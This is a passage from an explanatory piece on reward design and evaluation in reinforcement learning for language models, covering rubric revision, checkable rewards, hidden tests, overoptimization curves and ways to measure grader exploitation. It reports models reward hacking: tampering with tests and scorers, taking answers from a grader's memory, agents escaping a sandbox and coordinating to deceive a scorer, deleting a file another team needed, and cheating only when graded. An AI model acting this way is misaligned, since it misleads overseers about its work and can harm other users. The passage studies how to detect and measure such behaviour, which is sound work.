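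The paper's own example illustrates that harm. A rubric for testing whether a gas is carbon dioxide rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Rezaei and colleagues suggest extra credit for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would reward a mistake. Comparing two answers shows how they differ, but someone still has to know which is better.

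The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with several versions of the reward. The table gives scores on 487 held-out prompts, where Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers against fixed, human-written rubrics. It also gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Reward used in training | Fixed human rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
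|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus criteria from single answers by the starting model | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus criteria from comparison with the starting model | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Plus criteria from comparison with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Adding criteria during training raised the score on the fixed rubrics by about two points. The added criteria did not count toward that score, so the policy had improved by a standard that the method could not change. But criteria drawn from single answers by the starting model produced nearly the same gain, and a team could collect those answers before training.

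The comparison methods have a clearer advantage on AlpacaEval, though much of the improvement disappears after correcting for length. Training on the human-written rubric alone raised the win rate by 16 points, but the correction removed the whole gain. The comparison methods kept a gain of two to three points over the starting model.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revised rubrics while training a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model uses search results to write initial criteria for each question, and these apply throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads a group of reports from the model being trained, including their search results, and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that one report found and the rubric lacks. Others penalize bad behavior, such as copying sources word for word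 to make citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini grades the reports. The system drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same and keeps a limited number of the others, choosing those on which scores vary most.

The final model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Most of that gain did not depend on changing the criteria. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, revising the rubrics added at most two points over keeping the initial ones, although the gap widened during training. The benchmarks used their own human-written or human-checked rubrics, so this gain was also measured against a fixed standard.

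In both methods, a language model decides which differences matter, and no person reads outputs during training. In the EvalGen study, by contrast, people discovered what they wanted by reading outputs. The two training studies show that automatic revision can improve scores somewhat, but not that it reproduces what a person would learn by reading. Szymanski and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does, since the models in their study were poor at noticing what was missing from an answer.

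### Learning from outputs before freezing the rubric

A team can also compare outputs first and then keep the same rubric for the whole run. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Handshake AI, describes a method that collects answers from a stronger and a weaker model and measures how often each model meets each criterion. The method removes a criterion if the weaker model meets it more often than the stronger one by over ten percentage points. It also has a model write an answer that meets every criterion, then asks a reviewer who has not seen the rubric what the answer lacks. This imitates what a policy does in training and may expose some gaps in the rubric early.

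The company reports that a model trained on these rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, than one trained on rubrics from the strongest rival generator. But the pruning rule relies on the stronger model giving better answers in every respect. If the stronger model flattered users more often, the rule could delete a criterion against flattery.

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use outputs to repair evaluation rubrics in *RubricCraft*, but they did not train a model on the results. In their invented example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas and another pastes in the same numbers as constants. Both satisfy a rubric that requires correct totals, but only the formulas will update when the user changes the data. Comparing the attempts reveals the missing criterion. The method then edits the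 rubric, grades the attempts again, and freezes the rubric once it passes review.

RubricCraft compared its final rubrics with ones a model wrote from only the task and the original spreadsheet. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded outputs with both. The benchmark's checker, which compares cells with a reference solution, had marked 312 outputs wrong because fewer than 80% of the required cells matched. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of these, while the comparison rubrics passed 42.6%. However, RubricCraft's rubric writer had better instructions and could see what the reference solution changed. Its first drafts did about as well as its final rubrics, so repairs based on a single attempt contributed little.

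Attempts from three different models led to repairs on 20 tasks whose rubrics had passed the review based on one attempt. Reviewing models examined 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. They also found the reference solution wrong on 11 of the tasks, so reading outputs can correct a standard that experts supposedly settled in advance. But some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models shared. Agreement among outputs is a reason to re-examine the standard, but a person still has to decide which is wrong.

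### Keeping scores comparable

The main objection to changing criteria is that scores from before and after a change are not comparable. The problem is worse when criteria change within a run. In DR Tulu, a criterion is dropped once every report meets it, and one that only some reports meet can replace it. Average reward can therefore stay flat while the reports improve. Shao and colleagues found that higher training reward did not always come with better benchmark results.

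A team can deal with much of this by numbering each version of its criteria and freezing one version for each run. It also saves the starting model's outputs and rescores them, along with the trained model's, whenever the criteria change. Hasanbeig and colleagues support part of this procedure. They attach a digital fingerprint to each accepted rubric, which exposes later edits. Their system can also regrade saved outputs, so that a change in score comes from the rubric rather than a fresh sample.

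The shop's emails show why the rescoring matters. Suppose the shop trains on version 1 of its six-criterion rubric, whose weights add up to 20, and the average score on the 200 test emails rises from 0.70 to 0.80. Staff then read replies to the separate emails reserved for developing the rubric and find that many ask for a photograph the customer has already attached. Version 1 gives credit for a next step, and asking for a photograph is an easy one to add. No criterion penalizes the reply for making the customer write again.

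Version 2 adds a failure criterion, "Asks for something the customer has already sent", with a weight of −5. If f is the share of replies that do this, the new average is

(20 × version 1 score + 5 × (1 − f)) ÷ 25

The shop applies version 2 to both models' stored replies to the test emails.

| Measure | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 score | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
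| Replies that ask again | 20 of 200 | 140 of 200 | +120 |
| Version 2 score | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.04 |

The apparent gain is now a loss. If the shop hadn't rescored the starting model, it might have compared that model's old score of 0.70 with the trained model's new score of 0.70 and concluded that training had changed nothing, which is wrong under either version.

Rescoring makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't measure how serious the new failure is. With these numbers, the gain becomes a loss if the penalty exceeds about 3.3 points, so the shop's staff should choose the weight before they see how it affects the totals. They should also read both models' replies, mixed together and without labels, because criteria based only on the trained model's faults would miss the starting model's. Publishing both versions' scores lets others see how much the conclusion depends on the revision.

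Stored outputs must also contain everything the grader needs. The spreadsheets in the RubricCraft study came without computed values, and its rubrics passed between 43% and 52% of one model's wrong outputs. After the researchers recalculated the spreadsheets, the same rubrics passed between 29.5% and 35.2%. A team that improves the grader or the way it presents outputs to it has to rescore both models, just as it does after changing a criterion.

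A team that freezes the rubric for a run gives up the step-by-step revisions that Rezaei and Shao and their colleagues tested. Those revisions gained about two points over fixed rubrics, and Rezaei and colleagues gained nearly as much using only the starting model's answers. For a short run, giving up the revisions is a small loss in return for a score the team can interpret. The widening gap in DR Tulu suggests that the loss grows with the length of the run. A team planning a long run could divide it into stages, read outputs from a checkpoint at the end of each, and revise the rubric before training continues.

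## The case for trusting a checkable reward on unseen tasks

The shop needs a rubric because no program can check whether a reply would settle a customer's claim. Competition mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, such as 204. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward on problems the model has never seen is the share of them it can solve. If that share rises, the model has become better at solving them. On this view, a team that can check answers needs no second measure of quality, because correctness is the quality it wants. A rubric or a panel of judges would only bring back errors that the check avoids.

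### Training on correctness alone

DeepSeek tried this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using GRPO to train a base model on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model had learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and the researchers skipped the usual step of first training it to imitate worked solutions. A program determined the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code against tests. The only other reward, weighted equally, was for putting the reasoning between designated tags.

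The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 15.6% for the base model. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The reward did not score the quality of the reasoning, but the model still learned to write longer solutions, verify its steps and try alternative approaches. A rubric would have imposed human ideas of good reasoning, which the researchers had suspected would limit what the model could discover.

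Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, so the program checked more than five million answers. People could not have graded that many, but a learned reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer, could have. DeepSeek decided against one for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies hack such models during large-scale training. An authoritative tone can raise a learned reward model's score, but it doesn't affect whether two numbers match. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

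A perfect check would also remove the objection that a policy can exploit the training grader's flaws on validation prompts as well as training prompts, because there would be no flaws to exploit. The team would then only need to test the policy further on new problems.

The argument works only if the check accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The new problems must also be different enough from the training problems to test what the team claims the model has learned. And the team must want nothing from the model besides right answers.

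### Checks that misjudge answers

Suppose a model solves a share q of its tasks. The check wrongly passes a share a of its wrong answers and wrongly fails a share b of its right ones. The measured score is then

score = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

With a perfect check, a and b are both zero and the score equals q. If they are small and stay the same, the score still rises whenever q does. But training can change them. In an invented example, a model solves 40% of its tasks both before and after training. The check passes 2% of its wrong answers at first and 30% later, because the model has learned to produce a kind of wrong answer that the check accepts. The score therefore rises from 41% to 58%.

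Even finding the final answer in a piece of text causes errors. In a small open experiment, a researcher had Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, write 500 answers to school mathematics problems. The prompt asked for the final number between two tags, and the researcher compared three ways of finding it. As the standard for comparison, the researcher used the verdicts of a stronger model, which had agreed with the researcher on 48 of 50 trial cases. The stronger model judged 140 of the 500 answers to be right.

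| What the program looked for | Right answers passed (of 140) | Wrong answers passed (of 360) | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct number anywhere in the text | 135 | 57 | 38% |
| The correct number as the last one in the text | 128 | 5 | 27% |
| The correct number between the tags | 44 | 2 | 9% |

The same answers scored 38%, 27% or 9% depending on where the grader looked for the final answer. The true figure was 28%. Searching the whole text gave 38% because it counted answers that mentioned the correct number in passing and then concluded something else. Searching only between the tags gave 9% because the model often left the tags out, so the grader failed most of the right answers. If training only taught the model to use the tags, its score by that method would roughly triple.

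Checks on computer code are harder to get right. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems, tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which it chose because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the benchmark. The rate for the other problems may be much lower, since broken tests are one reason models often fail a problem.

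Such flaws hold scores down, and when a test depends on a detail that the problem never mentions, they also give a model that remembers the published fix an advantage over one that works from the description. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A rise in the score could therefore come from better memory.

A team can estimate both error rates by having someone read a sample of the answers that passed and a sample of those that failed. It needs samples from the trained model as well as the starting model, since training can change both rates.

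### Code that passes its tests without solving the task

Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs. If the task is to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, but the tests use only three lists, a program that merely stores those three lists in sorted order will pass. An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files, may also be able to pass in other ways, such as by changing the tests or interfering with the program that runs them.

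Leading models do this in practice. METR, a research organisation that tests such models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. METR does not attribute this to misunderstanding, because the models, when asked, disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users did not want it. Auriel's *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, a practitioner's guide to reading what agents do, recounts a case METR caught in which an agent found the correct answer in the grader's memory, returned it and made its code appear faster than it was.

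DeepSeek's reason for avoiding learned reward models covers the weaknesses of those models but not the weaknesses of automated graders. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman thinks that models can hack automated graders but can only flatter or game rubric-based ones. Flattery doesn't work on a program that compares numbers, but the agent may be able to tamper with the machine that runs it.

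Hidden tests are the usual way to measure the difference between passing tests and solving the task. The team uses some of its tests for the reward and keeps the rest out of training, running them only on finished programs. The program with three stored lists would pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

In another invented example, the starting model's programs pass the visible tests on 40% of tasks and the hidden tests on 36%. After training, the figures are 70% and 45%. The visible score rises by 30 points and the hidden score by 9, so the gap grows from 4 points to 25. If the two sets of tests are equally difficult, the 9-point rise is the better estimate of the improvement.

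A program written in good faith can also fail on inputs its author never considered, so the gap doesn't show that a model cheated. Auriel describes an agent that had to stop a software package from raising an error over forward slashes in variable names. The agent's code passed every test it had written for itself but failed the reference tests. According to the record, the code passed the test for variable names but failed a more basic one, which looks more like a faulty repair than a trick.

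The gap can also be small when the model cheats. An agent that takes the answers from the grader's memory will pass the hidden tests too if the grader keeps their answers in the same place. The team has to run the hidden tests where the agent's code cannot reach the answers.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared ways of catching such behaviour. They took programming problems from an existing benchmark and made cheating easy, for instance by letting agents edit the test files. They then compared hidden tests, a detector for edited test files and a language model that judged whether the agent had cheated, checking all three against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little to it. This finding concerns detection, so hidden tests are still useful for estimating how much of a gain is real. But it counts against the claim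 that checkable tasks need no other measure, because judging the agent's conduct worked best. Model judges also make errors, so the finding does not justify using one to set the reward.

### New problems that resemble the old ones

Researchers usually test a trained model on held-out problems from the same benchmark it was trained on. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how much this establishes by training one model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then scoring both on the test problems. One would expect the second model to do much better, because it had practised the questions it was scored on.

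After reinforcement learning, the gap was close to zero on MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, and on HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions. Models that had learned by imitating worked solutions did show a gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that an ordinary split between training and test questions cannot distinguish general learning from a close fit to the benchmark.

If practising the exact test questions gives no advantage over practising others, then the model's score depends little on memorised answers, and a model trained on the other questions has improved at questions of this kind. The split can't show how far the improvement extends. A student who had learned only the habits of one textbook would do well on its unused exercises, as would a student who had learned mathematics. The gap would also be near zero if training mainly brought out abilities the model already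 had, since either set of problems could do that.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested models on problems that differed more from the training set. One test put addition before multiplication, making 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 74.8% on the standard problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and the model often kept to the usual order. That drop alone doesn't show that training caused the problem, because the starting model may have had the same habit. The view is harder to reconcile with the finding that, as mathematics problems became less like the training data, the specialised models' accuracy fell below that of the model before training.

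How much this matters depends on the team's claim. If it wants a model that solves one kind of exam question, the right test is questions of that kind that were not used in training. If it claims that the model has become better at mathematics, it needs to compare the starting and trained models on harder problems from other sources.

Even on the same kind of problem, training can raise or lower a model's accuracy depending on how the model produces its answers. In the small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, one version learned from a reward for ending on the correct number. Its accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325 when it chose its words partly at random, as it had during training, but fell from 0.46 to 0.32 when it always chose the most likely next word. The researcher tested only 50 problems after a single training run and extracted the answers differently for the two comparisons, so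 the fall may be an accident. A team should still test its model with the settings its users will have.

### Qualities that the check leaves out

The same experiment shows what can happen when a check is accurate but covers only part of the goal. The researcher trained the model on 100 problems with three rewards and measured its use of the tags and its accuracy.

| Reward | Share of answers using the tags | Accuracy |
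|---|---|---|
| Using the tags | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere in the text | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both, weighted 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

Rewarding only the format produced perfect formatting but nearly eliminated correct answers. Most of the decline happened within 20 steps, by which point accuracy had fallen to 0.06.

The second row shows a similar loss under a more sensible reward than formatting alone. When rewarded only for accuracy, the mathematics model became more accurate but almost stopped using the tags that the prompt asked for. Accuracy and tag use both improved when the reward included both. These were single runs with a tiny model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models, but the runs show that a quality outside the reward can collapse while the reward rises.

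DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a milder version of the problem. Its solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and at answering general questions. Its AIME score did not reflect these problems. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. They could not have judged that tradeoff by checking only whether answers were correct.

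### Training in faulty environments

When a task is impossible or its check is broken, cheating may be the only way to earn a reward. This problem became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

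In August, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what such training does to a model. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model, which they called "Hacker Opus", cheated on many benchmarks and chose to hack in a simulation of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. When nothing in the task involved hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than ordinary Opus. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

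Faisal gives a darker summary, saying that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misalignment. Both Faisal and Astral Codex Ten say the cheating spread beyond the tasks on which the model learned it. They place different emphasis on how far it spread, and Astral Codex Ten describes the limits in more detail.

Either way, the finding weakens the argument that a higher score on unseen tasks shows better output. A team's test tasks are new to the model, but they are graded, and Hacker Opus cheated on graded tasks. If the test checks have weaknesses like those in training, a cheating habit will raise both scores. The people who later use the model may never see it cheat, because their work isn't graded, but they also won't benefit from the part of the gain that came from cheating.

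### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which would have passed a check that measured only free space.

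The table combines rates from the tracker's own page with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences near the top mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide a concentrated problem. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheats in one of five runs on one scenario and never on the others.

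Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest of any model, and the next lowest was Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. A team therefore can't subtract a model's published rate from the model's score on another benchmark, and has to look for cheating on its own tasks.

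Both tests examine finished models, so they don't show which part of training produced the cheating. They do matter for comparing models, because equal scores on a benchmark that permits shortcuts don't mean equal ability if one model takes shortcuts far more often.

### Where the check is enough

The view is well supported for competition mathematics with numerical answers. Once a simple program has found the number in a model's output, it rarely misjudges it. A model that only writes text cannot alter the scorer, and the number is the answer the competition requires. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero had not seen the problems before, its 62-point rise on the AIME is hard to explain unless it solved many more of them. A rubric would have added little to that conclusion.

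The case for trusting a checkable reward is weaker for software, where the tests are incomplete and an agent may be able to reach the scorer. A team then needs hidden tests that run where the agent can't reach them, and someone to read a sample of what the agent did. Auriel estimates that reading ten full records takes about 90 minutes, which adds little to the cost of a training run. The team should also keep some of its checks for cheating out of the reward. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to cover their tracks from monitors.

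DeepSeek confined the argument to reasoning. To make DeepSeek-R1 useful for other requests, its researchers trained reward models on 66,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

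## The case for a measure kept apart from the reward

DeepSeek learned to keep its preference-based training short. A team can't tell when to stop by watching the training reward, because the reward can keep rising after the outputs have stopped improving. On this view, the training grader's scores are never enough to show that the outputs got better, so the team also needs a reference score that comes from people or a stronger grader and isn't used in training.

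### When higher scores meant worse summaries

Early evidence came from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer, and the policy trained on the reward model's scores. People preferred the largest model's summaries to those written by the original posters, and still did about 65% of the time after correcting for length.

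The researchers also tested how far they could train against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained policies against an earlier version, some lightly and some heavily, and asked people to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

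The finished reward model had a bias towards length that a policy could exploit, but its overall results did not show it. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edit only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

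### Measuring distance from the starting model

Having people judge many policies is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Since they had defined the gold score as the truth, they could measure the true reward at every stage.

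They plotted it against the policy's distance from the starting model, which they measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) ÷ p₀(y) ]

Here p(y) is the probability that the trained policy writes output y, and p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model does. If the starting model gives each of two replies half the time, and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence measures how much training changed the policy, whether for better or worse, and is zero if nothing changed.

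Gao and colleagues studied two ways of optimising against a proxy. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, involves no training: the policy writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores zero. The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks, and each method has its own values for both. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000.

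Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.4, for the reinforcement learning curve. It sets the training reward equal to d because Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

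| KL divergence | d | Training reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

The gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20. By 148, the training reward has nearly tripled and the gold score has lost its entire gain. Stopping somewhat before the peak sacrifices little, since the policy already has over 90% of its best gain at a divergence of 9.

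### Why the curve turns down

Gao and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to the proxy's errors on outputs unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random grading errors alone would not produce the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal spread, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score but never falls.

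Larger proxies had a smaller β, which delays the peak. In the example, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 41. Because the peak is so sensitive to β, it is risky to stop at a calculated point without measuring the outputs.

Limiting the divergence doesn't solve the problem either. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in GRPO, had the same effect as stopping early. It slowed the policy's movement but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although they warn this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also moved much further than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a limit that suits one method may not suit another.

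Retraining the grader on fresh labels during the run could help more. According to the formula, covering the same distance in k stages, with a new grader for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. Four stages would add about 2.5 to the peak of 1.79 in the example. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and it assumes that every new grader has the same coefficients. The fresh labels would have to come from people, so retraining still depends on judgments outside the training grader.

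The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted those results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A team therefore can't use their results to calculate, from the amount of preference data it has, how long it can train before its output gets worse.

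Gao and colleagues' gold model was also only a substitute for people, so their experiment measured the damage from a proxy that imitates its labels imperfectly, but not the damage from labels that fail to reflect what people want.

### Counting undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues made a similar comparison for rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions, in each field once with a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the checkpoint answered 300 held-out prompts. The training grader and the panel of three stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in score came from the grading.

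A gap between the two scores could date from before training. To isolate what the policy was learning, the researchers looked only at credit it had gained since the previous checkpoint. For a criterion with weight w, let N = 1 if the training grader credits it now but did not do so last time, and let J = 1 if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise each is 0. Then

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J ÷ Σ w·N

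The next table applies the formula to an invented reply about the broken kettle.

| Criterion | Weight | Newly credited? | Panel members who reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the remedy the customer is owed | 5 | Yes | 0 |
| Asks for a photograph and explains how to send it | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Confirms that the claim will cost her nothing | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| Names the fault she described | 1 | Yes | 2 |
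| Gives a date for the shop's decision | 4 | No, credited last time | 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects credits with a combined weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 40%. The last criterion doesn't count because its credit isn't new. The credit for the fault criterion counts as sound because one panel member accepted it, which makes the rate a conservative estimate.

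| Field | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of newly earned credit was for things that the whole panel said were missing. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, that share also rose by about 25 points, from near 39%.

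The rate can rise because deserved gains have slowed, even if the policy is exploiting its grader no faster than before. If the policy gains 60 deserved credits and 40 undeserved ones between two checkpoints, the rate is 40%. If deserved gains then fall to 20 and undeserved ones stay at 40, the rate rises to 67%. The rate shows only the makeup of the latest gains, so a team should read it alongside the reference score. In the weak-grader runs, the panel's score levelled off while the training reward kept climbing.

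Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern on an outside benchmark when they tested the medical checkpoints on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain since the start of training. It still scored higher than the starting model, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the decline. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and held nearly steady.

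With the strong grader, training reward and the panel's score stayed close throughout. The training reward would have been a reasonable guide in those runs, but the researchers could know this only because they had the panel. Even the panel's score measured only how well answers met the rubric, not whether the rubric was complete.

### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the credits that the panel unanimously rejected into three kinds of error. The invented reply about the kettle contains an example of each.

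In the largest group, 36.0%, the answer met the criterion only in part. For example, a reply might ask for a photograph without explaining how to send it. In another 34.6%, the grader credited the answer with something it had not stated. For example, a promise to send a replacement might suggest that the customer will pay nothing, but it does not confirm this. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted something too vague or merely related, such as "soon" in place of a date.

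The graders credited partial matches even though they were explicitly instructed to credit a criterion only if the answer met all of it. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training or between fields. A team can therefore learn which kinds of error to look for by reading a sample of early ones, though it can't assume errors will stay as rare.

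The classification also has a weakness. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, described why each credit was wrong, and a smaller model from the same family sorted the descriptions. If the whole panel misread a criterion that the training grader had read correctly, GPT-5.4 would still explain the grader's credit as an error, and the classification would not reveal the panel's mistake.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

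Consulting three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They found one they call the self-internalization gap.

They first put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the same policy found those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

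gap = average of [ log p(answer without rubric) − log p(answer with rubric) ]

The gap is averaged over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. A gap of −0.5 means that a typical token is about 0.61 times as probable without the rubric as with it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with the rubric and its answers without it.

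In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak graders, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed. A plausible reason is that wording that only fools the training grader does not resemble what the policy writes when it can see the rubric, so learning that wording would not bring its ordinary answers any closer to the ones it writes with the rubric.

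The researchers checked whether the gap closed in the weak-grader runs because the answers written with the rubric got worse, and found that the panel's scores for those answers stayed high. Answer length did not explain the pattern either, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

For the three sizes of policy trained on medicine with the weak grader, the researchers calculated how much of the panel's score a team would lose, relative to the best checkpoint, by using each signal to choose one. Choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13%, and choosing by training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so even the worse choice lost little by the panel's measure. The gap also depends entirely on the rubric, so it can approach zero while the policy learns to satisfy bad criteria. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much these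 results vary between runs.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, a grader has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of the outputs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem easier to study by planting a bias themselves. One model scored each output against its rubric. Another checked for a particular feature. In the main experiments, the reward was

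reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the output has the feature

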